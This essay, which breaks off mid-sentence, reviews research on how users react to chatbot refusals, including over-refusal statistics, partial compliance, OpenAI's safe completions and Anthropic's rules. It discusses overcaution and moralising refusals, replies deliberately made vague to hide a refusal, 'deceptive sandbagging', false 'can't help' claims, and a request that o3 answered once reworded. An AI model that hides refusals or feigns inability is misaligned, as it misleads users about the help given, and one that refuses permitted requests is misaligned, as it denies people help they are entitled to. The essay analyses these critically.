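A more direct approach is to ask people what they want an assistant to refuse. Zheng and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!*, did so at the end of an experiment with 480 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. The question was "What kind of content or requests do you believe chatbots should refuse to fulfill?" Participants could tick any of the following, or none of them:

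- **Offensive language:** requests that lead the chatbot to produce it.
- **Dangerous or sensitive topics:** requests that lead the chatbot to promote illegal activities, cause physical harm or produce sexual content.
- **Privacy violations:** requests for private information, such as a person's address or a company's trade secrets.
- **False information:** requests that lead to mistaken beliefs, often with the aim of misinforming others.

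Participants ticked more than one option on average, and they tolerated some categories more than others. This fits the view, because people who objected equally to every refusal would have no reason to distinguish between them.

The wording of the options makes agreement easy, though. Each one describes the request as leading to something bad, so a person who accepts the description has almost accepted that the chatbot should refuse. Real requests don't come labelled this way. In the same experiment, one of the privacy requests was "What is the best way to gather someone's family history?", and one of the requests about false information asked for the benefits of a balanced diet. Someone who ticked both categories could reasonably be annoyed if the chatbot refused either request. The answers show which kinds of harm people want an assistant to prevent, but not how much inconvenience they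 would accept in return.

The options also don't separate harm to the user from harm to others. Privacy violations nearly always affect somebody else, but dangerous topics can involve either kind of harm. Zheng and colleagues' example of a dangerous topic is a person who has accidentally shot himself in the foot and wants to remove the bullet at home. A participant who ticked that option may have been thinking of a risk to the user, as in this example, or of a risk to others, such as a request for help making a bomb.

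The category of a request made very little difference to how ethically appropriate participants rated individual replies. On a seven-point scale, replies to privacy requests scored 0.29 points higher than replies to dangerous ones, and category explained about half of one per cent of the variation in scores. These averages combine refusals with full answers, so they don't show that people accepted refusals more readily for privacy requests. They do suggest that the distinctions people draw between categories in general have little influence on how they judge a particular reply.

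### Approving of a rule and wanting it for oneself

The same participants had given their highest ratings to full answers, even when the researchers had assigned them a malicious motive for asking. They were only playing a part, but the contrast points to a problem for any survey of this kind, which is that a person can believe assistants should refuse certain requests and still want their own requests answered.

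*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) shows how a survey can separate these judgements. Participants read descriptions of possible uses of AI, then say whether such a technology should exist, whether they would use it themselves, and what circumstances would change their minds. In a similar survey about refusals, respondents could first say whether an assistant should refuse to provide home addresses, then whether they would choose one that refused, and finally what exceptions they would want. Someone tracing a lost relative might approve of the rule but avoid the assistant, and ask for an exception for families.

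The best-known evidence of a gap between what people think is moral and what they want for themselves comes from driverless cars. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about a car that must either kill its passenger or drive into a group of pedestrians. About three quarters thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People liked the idea of others buying cars that would do this, but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. They also disapproved of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law.

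Bonnefon and his colleagues called this a social dilemma because everybody would be safer on average if all cars minimised deaths, yet each passenger is safer in a car that puts its passengers first. Refusals can create a similar dilemma. Everyone's address is safer if all assistants refuse to reveal it, but each user gets more from an assistant that makes an exception for them. If people reason about assistants as they do about cars, a survey could find that large majorities support refusals that protect other people, even though the same people complain when an assistant refuses them.

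However, the passenger would lose their life, while the user usually loses only an answer, so the user should have a much weaker selfish reason to oppose the rule. But hardly any passenger will ever face the choice in the survey, and someone who uses an assistant every day may be refused many times. Small losses that recur can cause more resentment than a terrible loss that remains hypothetical.

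The passenger and the user can also differ in their responsibility for the danger. The passenger has done nothing to endanger the pedestrians, but a user who wants a former partner's address to frighten her is the source of the danger, and most people would not think it unfair to refuse him. The comparison works much better for an honest user whose request could also serve a harmful purpose, such as a woman looking for the landlord who kept her deposit. Like the passenger, she is made worse off to protect people she has never threatened.

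She also knows that she means no harm, which the assistant doesn't know. The passenger has no equivalent knowledge, since in the survey the pedestrians will certainly die unless the car swerves. Without being selfish or inconsistent, the woman can support a rule against giving out addresses, understand why it exists and still believe that it shouldn't apply to her, because nobody needs protecting from her. She thinks the refusal is a mistake, but a survey about the rule alone would count her as someone who accepts it.

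## The view that wording matters more than the reason

On the view that wording matters more than the reason, the reaction of the woman looking for her landlord's home address depends mainly on how the assistant turns her down. Whether the refusal protects the landlord, protects her or reflects missing data matters much less. The assistant might say only "I can't help with that", explain that home addresses are private, suggest a way to send the landlord a legal notice, or warn her that stalking is wrong. Its developers can decide which of these replies it gives, even though it can't check whether she is honest.

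People who hold this view tend to count both the phrasing of a refusal and the amount of help that comes with it as wording. But an apology and a good explanation give the woman nothing she can use, while general advice on tracing landlords may help her somewhat. If users prefer the general advice, that may have little to do with tact.

### Experiments on styles of refusal

Wester and colleagues, in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), compared four styles of refusal: a brief one without any reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and a diverting one, which steers the user towards something else. One of their two studies dealt with refusals based on the technical limitations of language models. The other dealt with refusals based on social policy restrictions, which can protect users, other people or the company behind the model.

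Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Every style left the request unfulfilled, so the differences must come from how the model refused. But comparing refusals can only show which one people dislike least, not how much more they would have liked an answer.

The main experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!*, which came before the survey of what chatbots should refuse, also included full answers. Each of the 480 participants rated replies from four chatbots, one for each category of harm in that survey. For each chatbot, participants picked two topics from a list of five and read a request on each, along with a motive to imagine having, which was harmless for one request and malicious for the other. After every reply, they answered ten questions on seven-point scales. Each participant evaluated eight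 replies, for a total of 3,840 evaluations.

The requests sounded innocent. "How do vaccines work?" could come from a medical student or from someone writing a speech to convince the public that vaccines are harmful. In most of the malicious stories, the user would harm other people, for example through blackmail, identity theft or a Ponzi scheme, so a refusal is a third-party refusal. Refusing the same request from someone with a harmless motive is an over-refusal.

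One of the privacy requests was "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" The harmless user wants to rescue a relative's family photos and messages. The malicious one wants to expose someone else's private conversations. Zheng and colleagues defined five types of reply, and the table applies their definitions to this request, with invented wording:

| Type of reply | How it might read |
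|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because it could expose somebody's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't go into recovering deleted messages, but I can explain how to back up a phone so that you don't lose any in future." |
| Partial compliance | "It's sometimes possible to recover deleted messages. A lot depends on the phone, the age of the messages and whether a backup exists." |
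| Full answer | "Look in the messaging app's recently deleted folder first. If the messages aren't there, save anything newer and restore the phone from a backup that predates the deletion." |

In partial compliance, the assistant gives general information without usable detail and doesn't mention that anything is missing. GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance, so participants couldn't influence them.

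The average ratings below follow from the study's regression results. A high score is good in every column except "frustrating".

| Type of reply | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
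| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

After a direct refusal, participants rated their willingness to use the chatbot again at 2.51 out of 7, three points lower than after a full answer. After partial compliance, the drop was less than half as large.

Comparing direct refusals with explained ones is the best test of phrasing alone, because neither gives the user any of the information. Explaining the refusal recovered about 22% of the satisfaction lost with a direct refusal and 27% of the lost willingness to use the chatbot again, but 39% of the loss in ethical appropriateness. A reason seems to do more to persuade people that the assistant was right than to make them happy with the outcome. Partial compliance recovered 59% of the loss in both satisfaction and willingness, but much of its advantage may come from the information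 it gave participants rather than from tact.

Each participant saw only one explained refusal, so the result may not hold for users who are refused often. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining capability refusals helped little once refusals were frequent.

Redirection did worse than Wester's results would suggest. Participants rated it no more satisfying than an explained refusal, and less appropriate. Every reply in Wester's studies was a refusal, whereas half the replies in this study were full answers. An offer to discuss phone backups may seem weak right after a full answer to the previous question.

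### How much the user's motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues measured the influence of each factor with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (η² = 0.219), and the motive for 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). On average, a malicious motive raised the rating by only 0.07 points.

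That looks like decisive evidence that wording matters and the reason doesn't, but the average is misleading. A malicious motive ought to make a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less so, and an average over both can hide the two effects. The study's regression results also allow approximate averages for each motive:

| Type of reply | Appropriate (harmless motive) | Appropriate (malicious motive) | Would use again (harmless motive) | Would use again (malicious motive) |
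|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

When their motive was malicious, participants rated a direct refusal as about one point more appropriate and a full answer as about 0.3 points less appropriate. Half of all the replies were full answers, so these shifts almost cancel out and leave a tiny overall effect of 0.07.

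The table also contradicts one of the study's conclusions. Zheng and colleagues write that participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than participants with a harmless one. They based this on the regression terms for how a malicious motive changes the effect of each refusal. But the regression also includes a negative term for replies that don't fit the motive, which is 0.74 points for willingness to use the chatbot again. This term applies when a chatbot refuses a harmless request but not when it refuses a malicious one. Including it reverses the conclusion for all three open refusals. For partial compliance, the two groups were about equally willing to use the chatbot again.

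So the experiment gives some support to the view that users accept refusals they think justified. Participants rated a direct refusal about one point more appropriate when their motive was harmful than when it was harmless. For those with a harmless motive, adding an explanation raised the rating by about the same amount. On this measure, having a good reason to refuse and stating a reason mattered about equally, in contrast to the large gap between 0.0004 and 0.219.

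Part of the effect of motive may come from how the experiment paired replies with motives. Participants whose harmless request was refused also saw the same chatbot fully answer a malicious one. That contrast may have annoyed them, and a user who saw only the refusal might mind it less.

The study's main finding is that "alignment" shapes reactions far more than motive does. In AI safety, the word usually means training a model to act in line with human values. Zheng and colleagues use it for the match between reply and motive, so fully answering a harmless request is aligned and refusing it is misaligned. They also use it for participants' survey answers about how well the reply matched their expectations of what the chatbot should share.

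The headline finding rests on the survey question about expectations, which had an η² of 0.73 for satisfaction and 0.61 for willingness to use the chatbot again. But people who are dissatisfied with a reply will usually also say that it fell short of their expectations, and participants answered both questions within a minute or so of each other. The two answers are correlated, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. The match that the researchers controlled accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in ethical appropriateness.

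All of these results depend on role-play, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character. The one-point difference for direct refusals suggests that many took the motive into account, but a volunteer pretending to be a blackmailer may not react as a real one would. The researchers also screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful. The full answer to the anti-vaccine speechwriter, for example, was an ordinary account of how vaccines work, so the high ratings for full answers don't show that people want chatbots to help with crimes.

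### Whether partial compliance is honest

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse, though they also say it creates "an illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o to write replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague. The objection is that users like these replies because they don't realise the assistant has refused.

The ratings partly support this objection. Participants rated the chatbot's transparency about its decisions on what to disclose at 4.41 for partial compliance and 4.25 for an explained refusal, so a reply designed to conceal a refusal seemed at least as open as one that stated the refusal and gave the reason. Participants did notice that something was missing, but they may have thought the chatbot just wasn't very good. On how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they rated partial compliance 1.3 points below a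 full answer and an explained refusal 3.4 points below.

Concealing a refusal can hurt honest users. Suppose a man wants to recover his late mother's messages and gets a vague reply about backups and the age of the phone. He may conclude that nobody can tell him more. If the assistant had refused openly, he would at least know to ask a repair shop.

Vagueness can have advantages. People often decline each other's requests vaguely to spare feelings, and an assistant that says "I'm leaving out the details in case you misuse them" implies the accusation that partial compliance otherwise avoids. Vagueness may also protect third parties slightly better, because it gives someone with bad intentions no sign that rephrasing the request is worth trying.

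*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, allows Claude to withhold its reasons for not helping, but not the fact that it isn't helping. When Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it can do no better. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes this passage with approval.

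These rules permit a direct refusal, the reply participants liked least, because it is open about refusing even though it gives no reason. They forbid partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, which participants liked best after a full answer, because it isn't open about refusing. A developer that follows such rules has to accept some loss of satisfaction for the sake of honesty, or find a reply that is open about refusing and that users like nearly as much.

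Refusals in which the assistant claims it can't help raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a post about Claude models doing this, compares it to a parent telling a toddler there are no more raisins when the parent has really decided she's had enough. "I don't have access to addresses" would probably annoy the woman looking for her landlord less than "I won't give you his address", since it doesn't suggest she might be dangerous. But the gentler wording is a lie if the assistant could find the address.

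Testing a reply that gives the same general information as partial compliance, but then says that the assistant has left out the details and why, would help show how much partial compliance's ratings depend on concealment. If users rated this reply as highly as ordinary partial compliance, developers could get the higher ratings without deceiving users. If the rating fell to the level of an explained refusal, most of the benefit would come from users not knowing that details were left out. The closest reply in the experiment was redirection, which is open about refusing but offered information on a different topic, so its ratings can't settle the question.

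### Training models to help as far as they safely can

Models seldom use partial compliance unless asked to. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusals first when the user's motive was malicious.

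OpenAI has since changed how it trains its models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older method taught a model either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, which made its behaviour depend heavily on phrasing. They asked o3, a model trained by the older method, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 supplied them when the request read like an engineering exercise, but replied only that it couldn't help when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

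The newer method, safe completion, trains a model to help as far as the safety rules allow, even where it might otherwise refuse outright. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without practical detail, and a refusal that comes with a brief reason and an alternative. It then practises on many requests and receives a score for each reply:

score = helpfulness × safety

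Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. For example, if a user asks how car thieves work, a detailed manual might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving an overall score of 0 (all scores here are invented). A direct refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving an overall score of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's rules allow, might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its overall score of 0.6 is the highest of the three, so the model learns to give the overview.

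A model also earns credit for indirect help, such as a clear reason or a constructive alternative, so it does better to explain a refusal than to refuse without explanation. The user's purpose still matters in one respect, because the rules call for a polite refusal, even of general information, if someone says outright that they want to hurt people.

A safe completion need not be deceptive. When GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, received the engineering version of the firework request, it first said that it couldn't give detailed instructions. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without the numbers. This response is close to the open version of partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues left out. But a model could also meet the definition of safe completion with the vague kind of answer, because the definition doesn't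 require it to mention what it has omitted.

To find out whether people prefer the results, Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers with a good record in office-type work and showed them pairs of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply. They rated how safe each reply was and chose the more helpful one. One set of pairs compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and the other compared o3 with GPT-5.

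| Models compared | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness judgements were ties. The reviewers also judged which reply better balanced helpfulness and harm prevention, and safe completion won that comparison too.

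These human judgements are stronger evidence than the automatic scores in the same study. The grader was instructed to give bare refusals the lowest helpfulness score, so a method that replaces them with anything relevant was almost certain to score higher.

The reviewers, however, were observers, like the participants in the robot experiments, and the form encouraged them to consider possible harm. The results also average over harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, including ones that neither model refused. The "illicit behaviour" category covers both crimes against others and acts that mainly endanger the user. The results are therefore good evidence that people prefer the new models' replies overall, but they provide little evidence about reactions to refusals meant to protect other people.

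### The tone of current refusals

The refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models also show how phrasing has changed, though not how users react to it. Besides the stated reason, they recorded features such as whether each refusal apologized or told the user that the request was wrong. A refusal counted as calling the request wrong if it described the request as inappropriate, harmful or illegal, but not if it only named a type of forbidden content.

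| Model | Gave no reason | Apologised | Called the request wrong | Included safer help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 44% |

Apologies have almost disappeared from the refusals of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, which date from early 2026. No model softened its refusals with phrases such as "I may not be able to". The experiments suggest that users will probably like some of the other changes. GPT-5 gave a reason far more often than GPT-4o and frequently added safer help, as one would expect from safe completion.

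But OpenAI's models also became much more inclined to moralise. One training example from Yuan and colleagues suggests how this could happen. A user asks about paying for some gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The assistant refuses, mentions "the obvious ethical issues" and advises saving up for the earbuds. This third-party refusal includes a reason and an alternative, as safe completion requires, but it also moralises. A single example can't show that safe completion caused the change, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many other ways.

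Moral language was already common when refusals still began with an apology. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language that chatbots used to refuse "unsafe" requests. She found that apologies tended to lead into moral judgements, with the chatbots advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Her study also examined texts rather than readers' reactions. Together with the later figures from Li and colleagues, it suggests that developers have removed the apologies but kept the moral judgements.

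It is unclear whether users mind moralising in a refusal. In Zheng's experiment, explained refusals did better than direct ones, so mentioning a possible harm is apparently better than leaving it out. But the experiment didn't compare saying that an answer could expose somebody's messages with telling the user that wanting it is wrong. In the Battleship study, people found the robot's rebuke too harsh only for the minor request. If the same is true of chatbots, moralising will do the most damage in over-refusals, where the user has done nothing to deserve it.

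Tone also varied with the kind of harm. Replies about suicide and self-harm, which are mostly refusals meant to protect the user, contained the most sympathy and the most apologies, but about 40% of them also contained a statement that the request was wrong. Li and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

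Refusals of requests about sexual and violent crimes, which protect other people, were the most explicit and the least likely to include safer help. They weren't the most moralising, although the participants in the robot experiments wanted firmer replies to worse requests. Some of these refusals expressed concern for the user in a way that could easily offend. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such sympathy treats the user as abnormal and can be as judgemental as open criticism. The advice might still be right for someone who is having those thoughts, but a novelist researching a fight scene would probably resent it.

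These differences in tone make it harder to compare how people react to refusals that protect the user and refusals that protect others. If a researcher used real replies from current models and found that people reacted better to refusals that protect the user, the cause might be whom the refusal protected or just its gentler wording.

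## Whether users mind less when the harm would fall on others

No published experiment with an AI assistant seems to have changed only the person at risk while keeping the request and the wording of the refusal the same. No study seems to have measured how paternalistic users find an assistant after it refuses them.

For their September 2026 paper, Nahar and colleagues reviewed research on how users judge refusals. They discussed studies by Wester, Pasch and Zheng, none of which separated harm to the user from harm to others.

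*PsychoSafe* at least covers both risks to the user and risks to others. Its dataset pairs 8,019 risky requests with supportive refusals, including 2,578 requests about suicide and self-harm, 1,998 about alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, and 3,443 about weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Instructions based on psychological research raised a model's average score for refusal quality from 72 to 92 out of 100. But the scores came from an AI judge, and the two people who checked its judgement on 50 replies were annotators rather than users with requests of their own. Even user ratings couldn't have isolated the effect of who was at risk, because the refusals about suicide offer crisis support while those about violence stress responsibility towards other people.

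Users might mind a refusal either less or more when it protects other people instead of themselves. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* extends Mill's harm principle to doctors, who on this view may limit a patient's freedom in order to protect other people but not in order to protect the patient. A user who shares that intuition will object less to a refusal that protects others than to one that protects her. But a refusal that protects others doesn't benefit her, and it may imply that she is dangerous.

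### Refusals in mental health support

The best evidence on refusals meant to protect the user comes from people who use chatbots for mental health support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 of these users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

Only 13 of the users had been refused while seeking support, so everyone in the survey rated written scenarios instead. They rated how each refusal would affect the person's mental state, within hours and over days or longer, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term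 effect, so people seem to have expected some immediate upset but little lasting effect.

Users' ratings varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 1.92 on a seven-point scale, so some users must have thought the refusals clearly harmful and others clearly helpful. Tang and colleagues also built the scenarios from 11 news articles and seven social media posts, most of which described bad experiences, so more typical refusals would probably have scored higher.

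From the interviews, the researchers concluded that a refusal is an experience with five phases:

1. The user forms expectations of the assistant, for instance that it will act like a friend.
2. The assistant decides that a message is risky and refuses, sometimes because it has misread the message.
3. The user reacts to the wording, which may sound like blame.
4. The assistant recommends a doctor, a crisis line or some other source of help.
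5. The user comes to accept the refusal, stays upset or looks for support elsewhere.

One man's story is the closest thing in this research to a report of paternalism. The man, who was over 65, had mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied, "I'm not able to give medical advice. You should speak to a doctor". He said this "infantilized" him, because he obviously knew he could see a doctor. He also began to wonder what the company would do with his information, since the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. But the reply may have had more to do with protecting the company from liability than with protecting him, in which case it wasn't strictly paternalism, even if it felt that way to him.

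His complaint also casts some doubt on the *PsychoSafe* scores, which give a refusal credit for referring the user to outside help. However, the *PsychoSafe* instructions call for referrals that suit the person's situation, and such a referral might have annoyed him less. In the interviews, users with little access to care were most likely to find a standard referral useless. A woman with a disability objected to advice such as taking a walk outside.

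The same woman said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer them to gentle changes of subject because she could tell what was happening. Her preference counts against the concealment in partial compliance, although she is only one experienced user. She also liked a companion app that apologised for "still learning how to talk about this topic", though that apology is honest only if the app is in fact still learning.

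Another interview seems to involve a refusal meant to protect someone else, though the study doesn't report why the chatbot refused. A man who used a chatbot for relationship advice asked it for help during an online conflict, and it refused. He felt "kind of betrayed", explaining, "you're on my side, you should be helping me". If the chatbot was protecting his opponent, he had a reason to think it had taken the other side that he wouldn't have had if it had refused for his own safety. He later decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help him.

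Another user also came to accept a refusal only later. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, and said it was like losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He recognised that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A survey taken straight after the refusal would have missed his change of view.

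Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that refusing a distressed person can itself cause harm. The person confides in a chatbot and begins to feel safe with it, but then a safety rule replaces its warm replies with a standard message. The person feels rejected when they most need help, and may be less willing to seek it again from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics treats as abandonment.

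They present this as a concept for others to test, not as a finding, and their main illustration is one anonymous social media post. Their proposed remedy, also untested, is for the chatbot to explain its limits before a crisis, offer a choice of safe next steps and make clear that the limits come from its design, not from anything the user did.

The argument is plausible, but the harm it describes comes from breaking off a relationship, no matter whom the refusal protects. If a distressed user threatened to hurt his brother and the chatbot abruptly ended the conversation, he might feel just as abandoned as if he had threatened to hurt himself.

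This is why people in distress are a poor comparison group for ordinary third-party refusals. Someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks may feel they have lost a friend when it refuses, which is a bigger loss than not getting a landlord's address. One of the professionals in Tang's study expected a hopeless or depressed person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The woman looking for her landlord is unlikely to react this way, and she is far more typical. According to OpenAI estimates that Ni and Yang cite, 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about a million of the 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

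Suppose a study found that users reacted worse to refusals about self-harm than to refusals to give out someone's address. They might resent the paternalism, but they might equally be distressed, attached to the chatbot or without anyone else to turn to. A fair comparison needs users in the same state of mind asking for the same thing.

### Support for laws that protect other people

Researchers outside AI have asked people about restrictions for decades, mostly restrictions on smoking, drinking and driving. In July 2018, Gallup asked 1,033 American adults about smoking bans. *Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers* reports a survey of 6,011 smokers in Germany, Greece, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Spain. A Harris poll on health policies, which Reason's *Harris Poll Reflects and Reinforces Incoherent Thinking About 'Public Health'* criticises, included both driving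 and diet. Some of the results were as follows:

| Restriction | Mainly protects | People asked | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in all public places | Other people | American adults | 59% |
| Total ban on smoking | Smokers and other people | American adults | 25% |
| Limits on smoking in cars with preschool children | Children | European smokers | Over 90% |
| Ban on smoking on bar terraces | Other customers and staff | European smokers | 9% |
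| Ban on texting while driving | Other road users and the driver | Harris respondents | 91% |
| New tax on sugary soft drinks | People who drink them | Harris respondents | 38% |

In the American figures, people appear to accept restrictions much more readily when others are at risk, but those restrictions also take away less. A smoker can obey a ban on smoking in public places by smoking at home, but would have to quit under a total ban. Gallup suggests that Americans may simply dislike complete bans. In the Harris poll, the texting ban lets drivers text once they stop, while the tax raises the price of every sugary drink.

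Research on alcohol has the same weakness. *A review of public opinion towards alcohol controls in Australia* found more than twice as much support for banning alcohol advertising within a kilometre of schools as for banning it everywhere. The reviewers take this as some evidence that people more readily accept rules that protect children. They may be right, but the ban near schools may also have drawn more support because it is much smaller.

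The European figures are more useful because they come from smokers, whom both rules would restrict. Both rules also protect other people, yet over 90% of the smokers supported one and about 9% supported the other, a ban on smoking on bar terraces. About 78% agreed that tobacco smoke is dangerous to non-smokers, so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain the difference. At least two thirds of the smokers must have accepted the danger and still not supported the terrace ban.

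Harm to others is not enough by itself to make people accept a restriction. How serious the harm is and whether the victims can avoid it also seem to matter. Unlike an adult who can move to another table, a small child can't get out of a car full of smoke. The findings about children are consistent across studies. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a meta-analysis of studies up to 2022, found that eight out of ten people favoured smoke-free cars when children were present, more than for any other place it examined. If users think about refusals similarly, they should accept one that protects a child much more readily than one that protects a film studio's copyright, although both protect third parties.

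Surveys of the general public probably overstate how readily users accept refusals, because a refusal restricts the user, while a question such as "Should assistants refuse to give out addresses?" mostly reaches people who have never asked for one. *Free to choose or free to lose* found that people whom a paternalistic policy targets oppose it more than others do, both in Denmark and across nine Western democracies. *Exploring public support for novel tobacco and alcohol control policies* found that people in Britain were generally less supportive of policies that affected them directly. An earlier review, *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, observed that people resist measures less when the measures target somebody else's behaviour.

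Many people also accept restrictions for their own good. Treger, in *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves*, reports that Americans in a national sample preferred taxes and bans to nudges for improving diets and reducing smoking. A nudge steers people towards a choice but leaves them free to make another. Respondents preferred nudges for retirement savings, and they rejected coercive limits on pornography and euthanasia. This suggests that a user might accept a refusal to plan a month-long fast but resent a refusal to discuss a risky investment, although both protect the user.

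Other research found less support for coercion. In the University of Bergen's *Paternalistic preferences in the United States* (2025), more than 80% of participants supported soft interventions, which leave the choice open, but only about a third favoured hard ones. In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and also found a general preference for soft paternalism, with striking differences between and within countries.

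Instead of refusing, an assistant can give a warning and then answer. Arena voters judged such answers much more favorably than refusals. A warning works well when the danger is to the user, who can read it and decide whether to take the risk, but it does little to protect a stranger from a user who means harm. Users might therefore have a better reason to resent refusals meant to protect them, because in those cases the assistant could usually have warned them and left the choice to them.

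During the pandemic, American participants in *Why we should care about moral foundations* rated harm to themselves as more important than harm to others. In a later round of the research, harm to self also predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated, while harm to others did not. These ratings concern people's reasons for protecting themselves, which may differ from the reasons they will accept for a restriction. Still, users may find a refusal more persuasive when the explanation is "you could be killed" than when it is harm to others, even if the first explanation is more paternalistic.

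### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats risk to the user and risk to others differently. Claude should weigh, among other things, whether a danger falls only on people who have consented to it. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should consider the user's welfare but generally give more weight to their autonomy. This is close to Mill's position, though less absolute.

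The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec distinguish less sharply between harm to the user and harm to others when they introduce the problem. They give self-harm instructions and advice that helps a user commit violence as two examples of the same kind of risk, and describe such cases as conflicts between empowering the user and preventing harm.

Rules like Anthropic's make it harder to learn from refusals that occur naturally. If a model usually lets adults take risks with their own safety, the refusals it still makes to protect users will mostly concern grave dangers such as suicide, while those it makes to protect others will cover many smaller dangers. A researcher who compared the two in conversation logs would be comparing different levels of danger as well as different people at risk.

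### An experiment that would answer the question

*Mandatory Protection* (Meemann and Simon, 2026) is a registered study of public rules whose design is close to what research on assistants needs. Meemann and Simon planned to show 2,400 people short descriptions of possible rules in Germany, such as compulsory cycle helmets or a ban on cigarettes. One group would read about the harm people may do to themselves, another about the harm to others, and a third about neither. Participants would then say whether they support the rule and how paternalistic it seems. The registration dates from May 2026 and contains no results.

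The study should show whether the same rule seems less paternalistic when people are thinking about its benefits to others, but not how people react when an AI assistant refuses a request they have just made. Some of the rules also fit one kind of harm better than the other. A ban on oil and gas heating, for example, is mainly about the environment, so people may not find a description of the harm to the household convincing.

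An equivalent experiment on refusals needs a request that really does endanger both the user and other people. Suppose a user asks for help staying awake on a long night drive. The assistant gives one of two replies, chosen at random:

- "I can't help with that. Driving when you're tired could get you killed."
- "I can't help with that. Driving when you're tired could get someone else killed."

The two replies each give a true reason that mentions one death, and their tone is the same. Each participant should see only one reply, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose of the experiment. The researchers should also ask participants afterwards whom the assistant was trying to protect, because a driver who reads about someone else's death may still assume that the assistant was worried about him.

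Satisfaction with the reply would be a poor main measure, since even the capability refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues scored close to the minimum. It would be better to ask participants how far they agree with separate statements:

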